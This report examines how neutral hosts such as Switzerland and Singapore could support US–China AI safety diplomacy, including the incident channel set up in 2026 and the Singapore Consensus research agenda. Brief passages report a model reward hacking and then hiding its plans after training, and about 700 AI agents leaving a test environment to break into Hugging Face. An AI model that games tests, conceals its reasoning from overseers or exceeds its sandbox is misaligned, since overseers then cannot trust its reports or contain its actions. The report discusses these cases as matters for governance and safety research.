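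In June 1994, North Korea was unloading spent fuel from which it could extract plutonium, and the Clinton administration was considering sanctions and military strikes. Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and came back with an offer of a nuclear freeze from North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, which made the Geneva deal possible four months later. Talks opened in Geneva on 8 July, stopped when Kim died that day, and resumed in August. The delegations met largely in their own diplomatic missions, so Switzerland provided little beyond a location and entry permits. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitored the freeze, and a consortium based in New York took charge of building the reactors promised to North Korea. The deal lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped supplying it with oil, and North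 Korea expelled the inspectors.

Oman did much more for the talks with Iran. Omani officials had already shown they could get results in Tehran by helping to free three American hikers whom Iran had imprisoned in 2009. In July 2012 Oman hosted a secret meeting in Muscat between American and Iranian officials, but it achieved little. At a second meeting in March 2013, William Burns, the deputy secretary of state, told the Iranians that President Obama would consider letting Iran enrich some uranium under strict limits. That June, Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had campaigned for a settlement, and the secret talks sped up.

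By November the two sides had drafted the core of an agreement, and they brought it to Geneva, where Iran was negotiating with the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Germany. Catherine Ashton, the EU's foreign policy chief, led the talks for the six powers. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister, publicly objected to parts of the draft, and the round of 7–10 November ended without a deal. Iran and the six powers agreed on a revised text on 24 November. Iran limited its enrichment and diluted or converted its most sensitive uranium, and the powers eased some sanctions for six months. The interim deal led to a full agreement in Vienna in July 2015, which the United States left in 2018.

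Oman had offered the channel before either the United States or Iran was ready to use it seriously, and had kept it secret for more than a year, though it did not bring about Obama's concession or the Iranian election. Geneva hosted the public talks, but the deal's main terms were negotiated elsewhere.

Singapore's contribution to the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un was practical. It spent about S$16 million, much of it on security, and obtained an exemption from UN sanctions for the North Korean delegation. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, visited Washington and Pyongyang in the week before the summit. Singapore had no part in the decision to meet. South Korean envoys carried Kim's invitation to the White House on 8 March, and Trump accepted it that day. He cancelled the summit on 24 May and revived it a week later, also for reasons unrelated to Singapore.

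Trump and Kim met in Singapore on 12 June 2018 and signed a short statement in which North Korea undertook to work towards complete denuclearisation, with no timetable or inspections. Singapore handled the logistics very well, but the two sides were as far apart after the summit as before, and neither leader had asked Singapore to help narrow the gap. The leaders' second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, broke down over how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for closing its main nuclear site.

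Oman's role between the United States and Iran is the case that supports the claim that intermediaries make a difference, but it depended on conditions that don't exist between the United States and China. The United States had no embassy in Tehran, and an American official seen with an Iranian by reporters would have caused a scandal. American and Chinese officials often meet openly.

### The official record on AI

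The table lists the main meetings that led to the US–China agreements on AI, including the trade talks that gave rise to the current AI dialogue.

| Date | Place | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Vienna | Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser; Wang Yi, China's top diplomat | Regular senior contact resumed |
| November 2023 | Woodside, California | Biden and Xi | Agreement to hold talks on AI |
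| 14 May 2024 | Geneva | Officials | AI talks; no joint result |
| 10–11 May 2025 | Geneva | Scott Bessent, US Treasury secretary; He Lifeng, Chinese vice-premier | Tariffs cut for 90 days |
| June–October 2025 | London, Stockholm, Madrid, Kuala Lumpur | Bessent and He | Trade truce repaired and extended |
| 30 October 2025 | Busan, South Korea | Trump and Xi | One-year trade truce |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Beijing | Trump and Xi | AI dialogue discussed |
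| 20 September 2026 | New York | Bessent and He | First AI dialogue within the trade talks |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington | Trump and Xi | AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | Understanding on humans in military decisions |

In May 2024, Geneva hosted the first meeting between the American and Chinese governments devoted to AI. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, a senior foreign ministry official, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. Each side issued its own account, and the two delegations never met again in that format. No one blamed the venue, as the delegations had come with different agendas that Switzerland had no means of reconciling.

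The two governments did agree on one limit that year. Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their published accounts.

The 2025 trade talks began under worse conditions. The United States had raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China had answered with 125 per cent. Bessent was already going to Switzerland to see its president, so it was easier to arrange a meeting with He without either side appearing to give way. They met at the residence of the Swiss ambassador to the UN in Geneva, and in two days cut the rates to 30 and 10 per cent. AI safety was not on the agenda, but the same two men later took it up.

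Talks between the United States and China had moved out of third countries by May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing. They discussed the idea of an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals from the summit. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum run from Stanford University, specialists found the promise of the governments' newly announced consultation channels uncertain.

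Four months later Bessent and He met in New York, at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a report on trade. China's commerce ministry later said the meeting was the eighth round of talks under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism and included the mechanism's first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

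On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted the speech with Bessent's proposal two days before. On 23 September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for shared rules. Amodei wanted governments to begin with limits that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally a global alert system. The next morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A few hours later Xi, standing beside Trump, spoke of keeping AI under human control.

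On 26 September, Beijing time, the US and China announced an agreement that set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

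The White House accepts bilateral talks and opposes a wider regime. Singapore or Switzerland can still host talks between the United States and China, but the White House would resist an invitation to a larger negotiation over binding rules. China prefers wider participation. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wanted more countries to have a voice in the discussion. A host would therefore have to decide first whom to invite, as Switzerland will when it hosts the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027.

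### The incident channel

The governments agreed on few details. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan found no definition of an incident in the White House fact sheet. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), included one sentence about the channel.

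The definition matters because the two sides seem to have different incidents in mind. Bessent's proposal covered threats to national security. Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that escape or slip out of their developers' control, and wanted the governments to settle which events to report, how fast, what information to share and what happens to a side that doesn't report. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers around the world. An American official could call that a crime between two private companies and say the US had no duty to tell Beijing. By Yuyuan Tantian's description, it would be a clear case for a warning, since the agents had left a test environment and some of the models' users are in China.

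Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism could work without strategic trust, because it rests on vulnerabilities the two countries share. It would need named contacts, an incident scale and emergency procedures, so that each side could establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School in Singapore agreed that a notification system was feasible but questioned whether the governments would use it well, and noted that it leaves out private companies. This seems a serious gap, because in both countries the developer will usually know about an incident first, and its government can't warn the other until it has been told.

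Past experience with direct lines gives some support to Harjani's doubt. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Chinese leaders were angry, had not yet decided how to respond, and did not want to talk, so the difficulty was not with the equipment.

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that the US-China AI channel was working. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but officials' statements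 later that month did not provide these details either.

### Whether the November round took place

The White House promised another exchange by November, and Xinhua reported that the next round would be in November. Bessent then said the dialogue would be "advanced" by the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release.

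Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and Trump named "super intelligence" among the areas for more cooperation. The account doesn't mention a separate round of the dialogue or specialists comparing tests. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in an opinion piece for the Chinese magazine Caixin that the next round was still due that month. Neither government appears to have announced one by 5 December, and there is no public record of a dialogue on pre-release testing. The officials may have met privately, or the two governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the round.

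Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in Shenzhen, though only one side has described it. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The narrower version might not cover a drone that picks its own target, which the broader one would.

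Xinhua reported that Xi said at the meeting that AI should always remain under human control, but its account did not mention the armed forces. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons was narrower but is better documented, because both governments published it.

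A similar mismatch followed the Beijing summit in May. The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared aim of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Having both sides approve a single text before the talks end would prevent this. A third party could insist on such a text, but two foreign ministries could also arrange it themselves, and neither government seems to have pressed for one on AI.

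### Do the United States and China still need a host?

Since May 2026, American and Chinese leaders have met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and they plan to meet in Miami in mid-December. Every AI agreement the two governments reached in 2026 came from meetings in the United States or China. The one official AI meeting hosted by a neutral country produced no joint result. On this evidence, direct contact has made neutral hosts unnecessary, at least while it continues.

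The earlier meetings complicate that conclusion. In February 2023 the US shot down what it said was a Chinese spy balloon, and China's defence minister declined Austin's call. Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna that May and in Malta in September, and those meetings prepared the Woodside summit, where Biden and Xi agreed to hold the AI talks. In Geneva in 2025, the two governments negotiated a way out of a tariff war. Officials met in third countries when relations were bad and stopped when relations improved, as one would expect if hosts matter most in a crisis.

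The talks moved to Beijing and Washington partly because higher-ranking people were meeting. Heads of government exchange state visits, while ministers and advisers often meet halfway. No one can show that the talks of 2023 and 2025 would have failed without a neutral site. Both governments wanted to stop the tariff war, and they could communicate through embassies and by telephone. Hosts probably helped the first meeting after a quarrel happen sooner and with less embarrassment for the side that had asked for it.

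Contact between the US and China could lapse again. At their Washington summit, Trump and Xi extended the trade truce by only two months and left its future to the Miami meeting, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argued that Beijing emphasized stability to gain time and hold off new tariffs and export controls. If so, China may become less interested in talks when Washington adopts such controls. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

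The AI dialogue is particularly vulnerable to disputes over other issues because it is part of the trade talks. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended talks on climate change and cancelled several military ones, although the dispute was not about climate. A breakdown over tariffs could stop the exchange on AI incidents in the same way. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the new emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable, but that effort has not yet faced a serious dispute.

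If it fails, Switzerland and Singapore are obvious places to start again, as are Vienna, Stockholm and Kuala Lumpur, so no single host is essential. Hong Kong could not serve as neutral ground for officials, because it is part of China and because the United States imposed sanctions in 2020 on John Lee, who has led the city's government since 2022. The UAE has arranged many prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, so it has recent experience mediating between countries at war.

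A host can help restart talks in weeks or months, but a warning about a runaway model may be useful for only hours. Switzerland could pass messages between Washington and Tehran on the night of Soleimani's death because it had represented US interests in Iran for nearly forty years, with a staffed embassy and known contacts on both sides. A third country relaying AI warnings during a diplomatic breakdown would need a similar mandate in advance and staff who understood the warnings. Washington and Beijing have little reason to grant such a mandate while their own embassies are open.

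## Drafting shared research agendas and treaty proposals

A host can also organise the writing that comes out of a meeting. When American and Chinese officials meet, the two governments write everything themselves, but a small state has much more say in Track 2 meetings and in texts that many governments sign. It can decide whom to invite, who writes the first draft and how to handle disagreements. It also has to decide how much the text should require, because people and governments sign more readily when it requires little of them.

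### The Singapore Consensus

In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris. On 26 April, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 AI specialists from 11 countries, many of whom were already in the city for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major AI conference. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to say otherwise.

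Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The American contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, MIT and Stanford. Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and European contributors from the EU's AI Office, the British and French safety institutes, Oxford and Cambridge. The list has nobody from the large Chinese companies that sell AI models and no US federal officials, since the only American public official on it worked for New York City.

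Eight academics planned the text: three from American universities, two from Tsinghua, two from the Mila institute in Montreal and one from Singapore. Their draft drew on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas already published by OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK's safety institute and others. All the participants commented on the draft over several rounds, in writing and in person. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing were officials of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the country's telecoms and media. The host therefore helped with the wording but left the scientific content to researchers whom both sides knew.

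The organisers avoided most disputes by keeping the scope narrow. They left out policy research, and contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers. Definitions of contested words such as "alignment" apply only within the text. The Consensus does report one disagreement, over whether humans could lose control of advanced AI within several years, which some experts find implausible and others likely. It presents dozens of research problems as important but doesn't rank them, so funders can't learn from it which to pay for first.

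It sorts them into three areas. Research on risk assessment tries to measure how likely and how severe a harm would be. One problem is measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a harmful task, such as planning a biological attack, when they have access to a model. Another is letting outsiders test a model securely. Ideally, the outsiders could not see the model's parameters and the developer could not see which tests they ran, so neither could steal from the other or cheat.

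Research on development concerns how to build AI systems that behave as intended. Some systems learn "reward hacking", earning a high score without doing the task. In one case, a model wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning and then passed programming tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Another problem is protecting open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can undo current safeguards with a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data.

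Research on control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong. One approach has weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, for example by judging a debate between them, but nobody knows whether this would work for systems far more capable than people. Shutting a system down is also difficult because it may run in many places at once, or do something critical, such as driving a car, that a backup has to take over.

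### What rivals can safely share

The Consensus also offers a test for choosing research that competitors could do together. It calls a topic an "area of mutual interest" if developers would gain from sharing the results widely. Boeing and Airbus compete to sell aircraft but share safety information, because a crash makes people less willing to fly on either company's planes. By this test, AI developers could share definitions of unacceptable risk, records of serious incidents and some methods for verifying that a developer has kept a promise.

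A topic can be only partly safe to share. A company that finds that its new model could help criminals worldwide has good reason to warn others, but its methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to publish.

The idea comes from a 2025 paper by Ben Bucknall and colleagues on where geopolitical rivals could cooperate in technical safety. They asked whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, and found that work on verification and shared protocols looked suitable. Those questions suit governments better than the Consensus's test does, because a company may be happy to publish an incident record that its government would keep secret to avoid revealing how to attack an important system.

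### What followed in Singapore

One of Singapore's stated aims for the text was to spur international research collaboration, according to SCAI's introductory page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* records that participants acknowledged it as an important document for future conversations. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials wrote that it could give south-east Asian governments a common language for research and regulation. Singapore chairs the regional working group on AI governance, so it has a way to spread that language.

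There is little evidence that funding followed the Consensus. At the opening of the second conference on 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, spoke of "offers of funding" for the research that the Consensus had prioritised, but she named no funder, amount or project (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*). There seems to be no public example of an American and a Chinese laboratory starting a joint project because of the Consensus.

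The conference continued and drew in some of those missing in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists contributors from 13 countries, including people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and one from the Emirati company G42. Five of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese institutions, up from two of eight. IMDA shared the secretariat with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, and the Future of Life Institute, an American group co-founded by Tegmark that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. A critic could fairly ask how much the secretariat shaped the text, though its authors included people from companies that the institute has criticised.

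The new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because its authors concluded from a year of AI misuse and malfunctions that prevention had gaps. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, which act on their own. For example, an agent should have only the access it needs, and people must be able to interrupt it. For each principle, the report describes the relevant rules in the US, China, Singapore and the EU, and the technical practices that companies use. Companies can apply this guidance without waiting for new science, so it is more immediately useful than a list of research problems.

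Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limits of a research agenda, writing that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods and that better methods will not help much without stronger incentives to use them. The contributors still disagree about which problems should come first.

### The International Dialogues and Hong Kong's forums

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are smaller than the Singapore meetings, and their participants ask for more. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, convenes senior scientists from China and the West, including Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. They have met in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, most recently in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

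In Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS participants proposed "red lines", including a ban on developing AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval. Six months later in Venice, they proposed the safety assurance framework that Singer describes, under which each developer would show its own government that it complies. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for independent audits. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes how governments could enforce shared standards, for example by refusing market access to developers that did not comply. Because these proposals make demands on governments and companies, an employee of OpenAI or Alibaba would find it much harder to sign them than a list of research topics.

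IDAIS has produced ideas that others used, but no publicly known joint laboratory or shared fund. Two months after the Beijing statement, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised at the Seoul summit to define risk thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. The promise closely resembles the statement, but Anthropic and others had been publishing such thresholds since 2023, so the scientists were not the only source of the idea. Their influence is clearer in the Singapore test for areas of mutual interest, since Safe AI Forum staff co-wrote the paper behind it. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin have also taken part in both IDAIS and the Singapore process.

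Hong Kong has forums where Americans and Chinese meet, but AI safety is a small part of their work. The US–China Hong Kong Forum gathers former officials, business people and scholars to discuss US–China relations as a whole. Its organiser is the China–United States Exchange Foundation, set up in 2008 by Tung Chee-hwa, the city's first chief executive. In 2018 the University of Texas at Austin turned down the foundation's money because of its links to the Chinese government, and American AI laboratories might be equally wary of a text that it sponsored. The forum does not seem to have produced a joint text on AI safety.

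Hong Kong's universities may be better placed. Li Cheng, who previously ran the China centre at the Brookings Institution in Washington, founded a centre on contemporary China at the University of Hong Kong in 2023. Its scholars publish research and receive American visitors, which can help China and the United States understand each other. But neither edition of the Singapore Consensus lists a contributor from a Hong Kong university, and no group in the city has organised a comparable drafting process.

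### Pugwash and the route from scientists to treaties

The best-known precedent for such dialogues began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. They included Americans, Soviets and a Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. Participants spoke for themselves, and the conferences' statements were not binding.

Some participants had, or soon gained, access to political leaders. Jerome Wiesner attended the Moscow conference in late 1960 and weeks later became President Kennedy's science adviser. The discussions also produced technical proposals. In the early 1960s the US and the Soviet Union could not agree on a nuclear test ban, partly because Moscow regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London suggested placing sealed automatic instruments, or "black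 boxes", in each country to record earth tremors without a foreign crew. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

The Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty of August 1963 therefore left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and needed no inspectors. The scientists had found a method that officials took seriously but could not settle how much intrusion their governments would accept. The AI equivalent would be a way to verify what a developer is training without revealing how. The Singapore Consensus lists this as a research problem, and IDAIS has asked governments to fund work on it.

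China's record in the Pugwash conferences is less encouraging. Its scientists stopped attending after 1960, as Beijing quarrelled with Moscow and built its own bomb, and did not return until 1985. No Track 2 host could have brought them back while the government was unwilling to let them attend.

### The Montreux Document

Switzerland has already helped produce a text that rival governments endorsed. In the 2000s, many private security companies were working in Iraq and Afghanistan, and many people believed that no law applied to them. In 2006 the Swiss government and the International Committee of the Red Cross began meetings with governments and specialists. On 17 September 2008, a year after guards from the American company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad, 17 states, including the US, China, Iraq and Afghanistan, endorsed the resulting Montreux Document.

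The Montreux Document on private military and security companies creates no new duties, so governments could agree to it without accepting more than they already had, at least in principle. Its first part sets out 27 statements of existing law and distinguishes the duties of the state that hires a company, the state where the company works and the state where it is based. The second part lists 73 good practices, such as checking a company's past conduct before hiring it. The drafters also left aside whether states should hire such companies at all.

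The Montreux Document had effects because others built on it. In 2010, 58 companies signed a code of conduct, and three years later an association in Geneva began to oversee it. The US State Department made membership of the association a condition for bidding on its main contract for guarding diplomats, which gave companies a reason to comply that the document alone had not. A Swiss law now also requires security companies that work abroad to follow the code. The system has mainly reached companies that want such customers, which Russia's Wagner Group did not.

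There is less existing law to restate for AI than for war, but there is some. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits making biological weapons, with or without AI, and under a 1949 judgment of the International Court of Justice a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm other states. A Montreux-style text could spell out what that duty requires when AI agents running in one country attack computers in another, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, including whom a government has to warn and when it has to act. Washington and Beijing might find such a text easier to endorse than a new treaty, although the Americans would probably worry about admitting liability.

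### A framework convention for AI

Singapore has since gone beyond research agendas to raise the possibility of a treaty. On 26 September 2026, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reported that he also saw a possible need for an institution to set common technical standards, citing the UN's telecommunications and nuclear agencies as examples. Balakrishnan thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the major powers and the money at stake. Singapore offered no draft and named no forum for negotiations, so it was inviting discussion of a treaty rather than proposing one.

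A framework convention splits a difficult negotiation into two stages. Governments first agree on an aim, some principles and a set of institutions, usually a regular conference of the parties, a secretariat and a scientific body. They also promise to report on their actions. Later they negotiate protocols, which are separate treaties with specific limits, and each government decides whether to join. States can therefore start before they agree on the hard questions, and the regular meetings and reports are meant to make agreement easier.

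Agreeing on a general treaty first and adding binding limits later has had mixed results. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to little more than research and cooperation on the ozone layer. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. Parties also had to stop importing those chemicals from countries outside the treaty. China joined in 1991, after richer countries had set up a fund to help pay for substitutes.

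The UN climate convention followed the same plan. Governments negotiated it in about 15 months and adopted it in May 1992. The US signed the convention's first protocol, agreed in Kyoto in 1997, but never ratified it, and the protocol set no emissions limits for China. Global emissions kept rising. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals and could sell substitutes, whereas every economy depended on fossil fuels. Frontier AI has few producers, like the ozone-destroying chemicals, but restraint is difficult, as it was with fossil fuels, because no substitute would let a company or an army give up its most capable models without falling behind its rivals.

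One framework convention on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. A Swiss official, Thomas Schneider, chaired the committee that negotiated it. The US signed it under President Biden and Switzerland in 2025, but China has not signed. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security. A UN convention on safeguards would have to cover the dangers that this one leaves out.

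The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh presided over the final stage of the talks on the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, and another, Rena Lee, led the negotiations that produced the 2023 treaty on the high seas. A chair from a small state with interests on several sides can offer compromise wording that larger delegations would reject if it came from one another.

### The calls of autumn 2026

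In the same week as Balakrishnan's speech, Singapore, 21 other countries and the European Commission signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for binding government oversight of frontier models in place of self-regulation by companies. The signatories' leaders met online on 28 October, when Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a much more modest first step. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would agree on categories of AI incident and what information to share, then test a secure way to exchange it. Wong took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. He wanted small groups of countries from different regions to develop such tools.

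On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Declaration. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The US, China, Hong Kong, Singapore, Switzerland and the UAE did not sign. In the full text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers commit to having ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, and recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way. They leave open whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help, and the text contains no deadlines or penalties.

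### Geneva as a place for global texts

The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is broader and less committed. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states invited alongside companies, academics and campaigners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US took part only at working level. The forum received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

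That ranking matters for Singapore's proposal because a treaty that dealt only with safety might get few signatures. Many governments would want it to give them access to computing power and skills, as the ozone fund gave poorer countries money. The Dialogue cannot negotiate such a treaty in any case. Its mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. A General Assembly resolution would have to set up a negotiating committee, as one did for climate in December 1990.

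Switzerland will host the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, a month after the New York session. It will be the fifth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, and its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the federal communications office, announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that Fabiola Gianotti will serve as the government's delegate. Gianotti directed CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, and worked there with governments that disagree on most other matters. Other organisations can hold preparatory events in the months before the summit.

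The office has described themes and consultations for the summit, but no treaty or other text that it wants the summit to produce. Switzerland still has time to prepare one, and its experience would suit either a Montreux-style statement of existing duties or a common set of incident categories based on Singapore's pilot. Switzerland would need to begin well before June, since the Montreux Document took more than two years.

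### Whether these texts bind anyone who matters

Critics of these efforts can point out that American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, and that neither government has accepted outside limits on them. President Trump has told the UN that he rejects global control of AI. A convention without the US would mostly regulate countries that have little to regulate, and even its members might accept only a duty to file reports. Negotiating it could also take years, while models change in months. Some who want strict rules are impatient too. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the September speeches, welcomed the calls for coordination but wanted practical solutions.

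The law of the sea suggests that whether a state joins a treaty matters less than critics assume. The US never ratified the 1982 convention, yet since 1983 its government has accepted the rules on navigation as customary law, and its navy relies on them. China did ratify it, but in 2016 rejected an arbitration ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. Both governments followed the rules that suited them. They might treat an AI treaty much the same way, so it would work best for rules that both already find useful.

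Such rules could include categories of AI incidents. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but have not published a definition of one. If 20 countries tested a set of categories and the categories worked, American and Chinese officials could copy them without signing anything, and would have little reason to mind that they came from Singapore.

Buyers can also make a voluntary text binding, as the State Department did with the code for security companies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to governments and businesses in most of the countries that signed the Paris Declaration, and those customers could write the declaration's promises into their contracts. Singapore and Switzerland buy too little AI to do this alone. The EU can go further because it can already restrict a model's access to its market. It would more easily recognise a standard that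 developers on both sides had helped to write.

This works much less well for limits on what developers may build. A ban on models that improve themselves would deprive the leading companies of an advantage that no customer could compensate them for, and customers cannot see what a laboratory trains for its own use. The US and Chinese governments would have to enforce such a ban themselves, and each would want proof that the other was enforcing it.

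## Matching one rule book to another

A company that has tested its model to satisfy one government would like other governments to accept the same tests. Otherwise it may have to hire new testers, fill in new forms and run a nearly identical test in each market. OpenAI can afford that, but a start-up may decide not to enter a second market.

Governments can spare companies some of this work with a crosswalk, a table showing which requirement in one rule book corresponds to which in another. It shows a company which of its documents will be useful elsewhere, though no regulator has promised to accept them. Under mutual recognition, each government agrees to accept evidence from the other's system, such as a laboratory's test report. This is harder to arrange because each government has to trust the other's testers, whereas civil servants can draw up a crosswalk by comparing two published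 texts.

Singapore already has mutual recognition agreements for smart devices. Its Cyber Security Agency labels products such as routers and cameras by how well they resist hacking. Finland agreed in 2021, and Germany in 2022, to recognise Singapore's labels in return for recognition of their own.

Recognition of a country's certificates can lapse for reasons unrelated to its products. Under an agreement in force since 2002, the EU and Switzerland accept each other's certificates for many kinds of goods. On 26 May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a wider treaty with the EU. New EU rules on medical devices took effect the same day, and the EU did not update the agreement to cover them. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their devices, even though the devices were no less safe than before. A Swiss certificate for an AI system could lose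 recognition in the same kind of dispute.

### The four places' own rules

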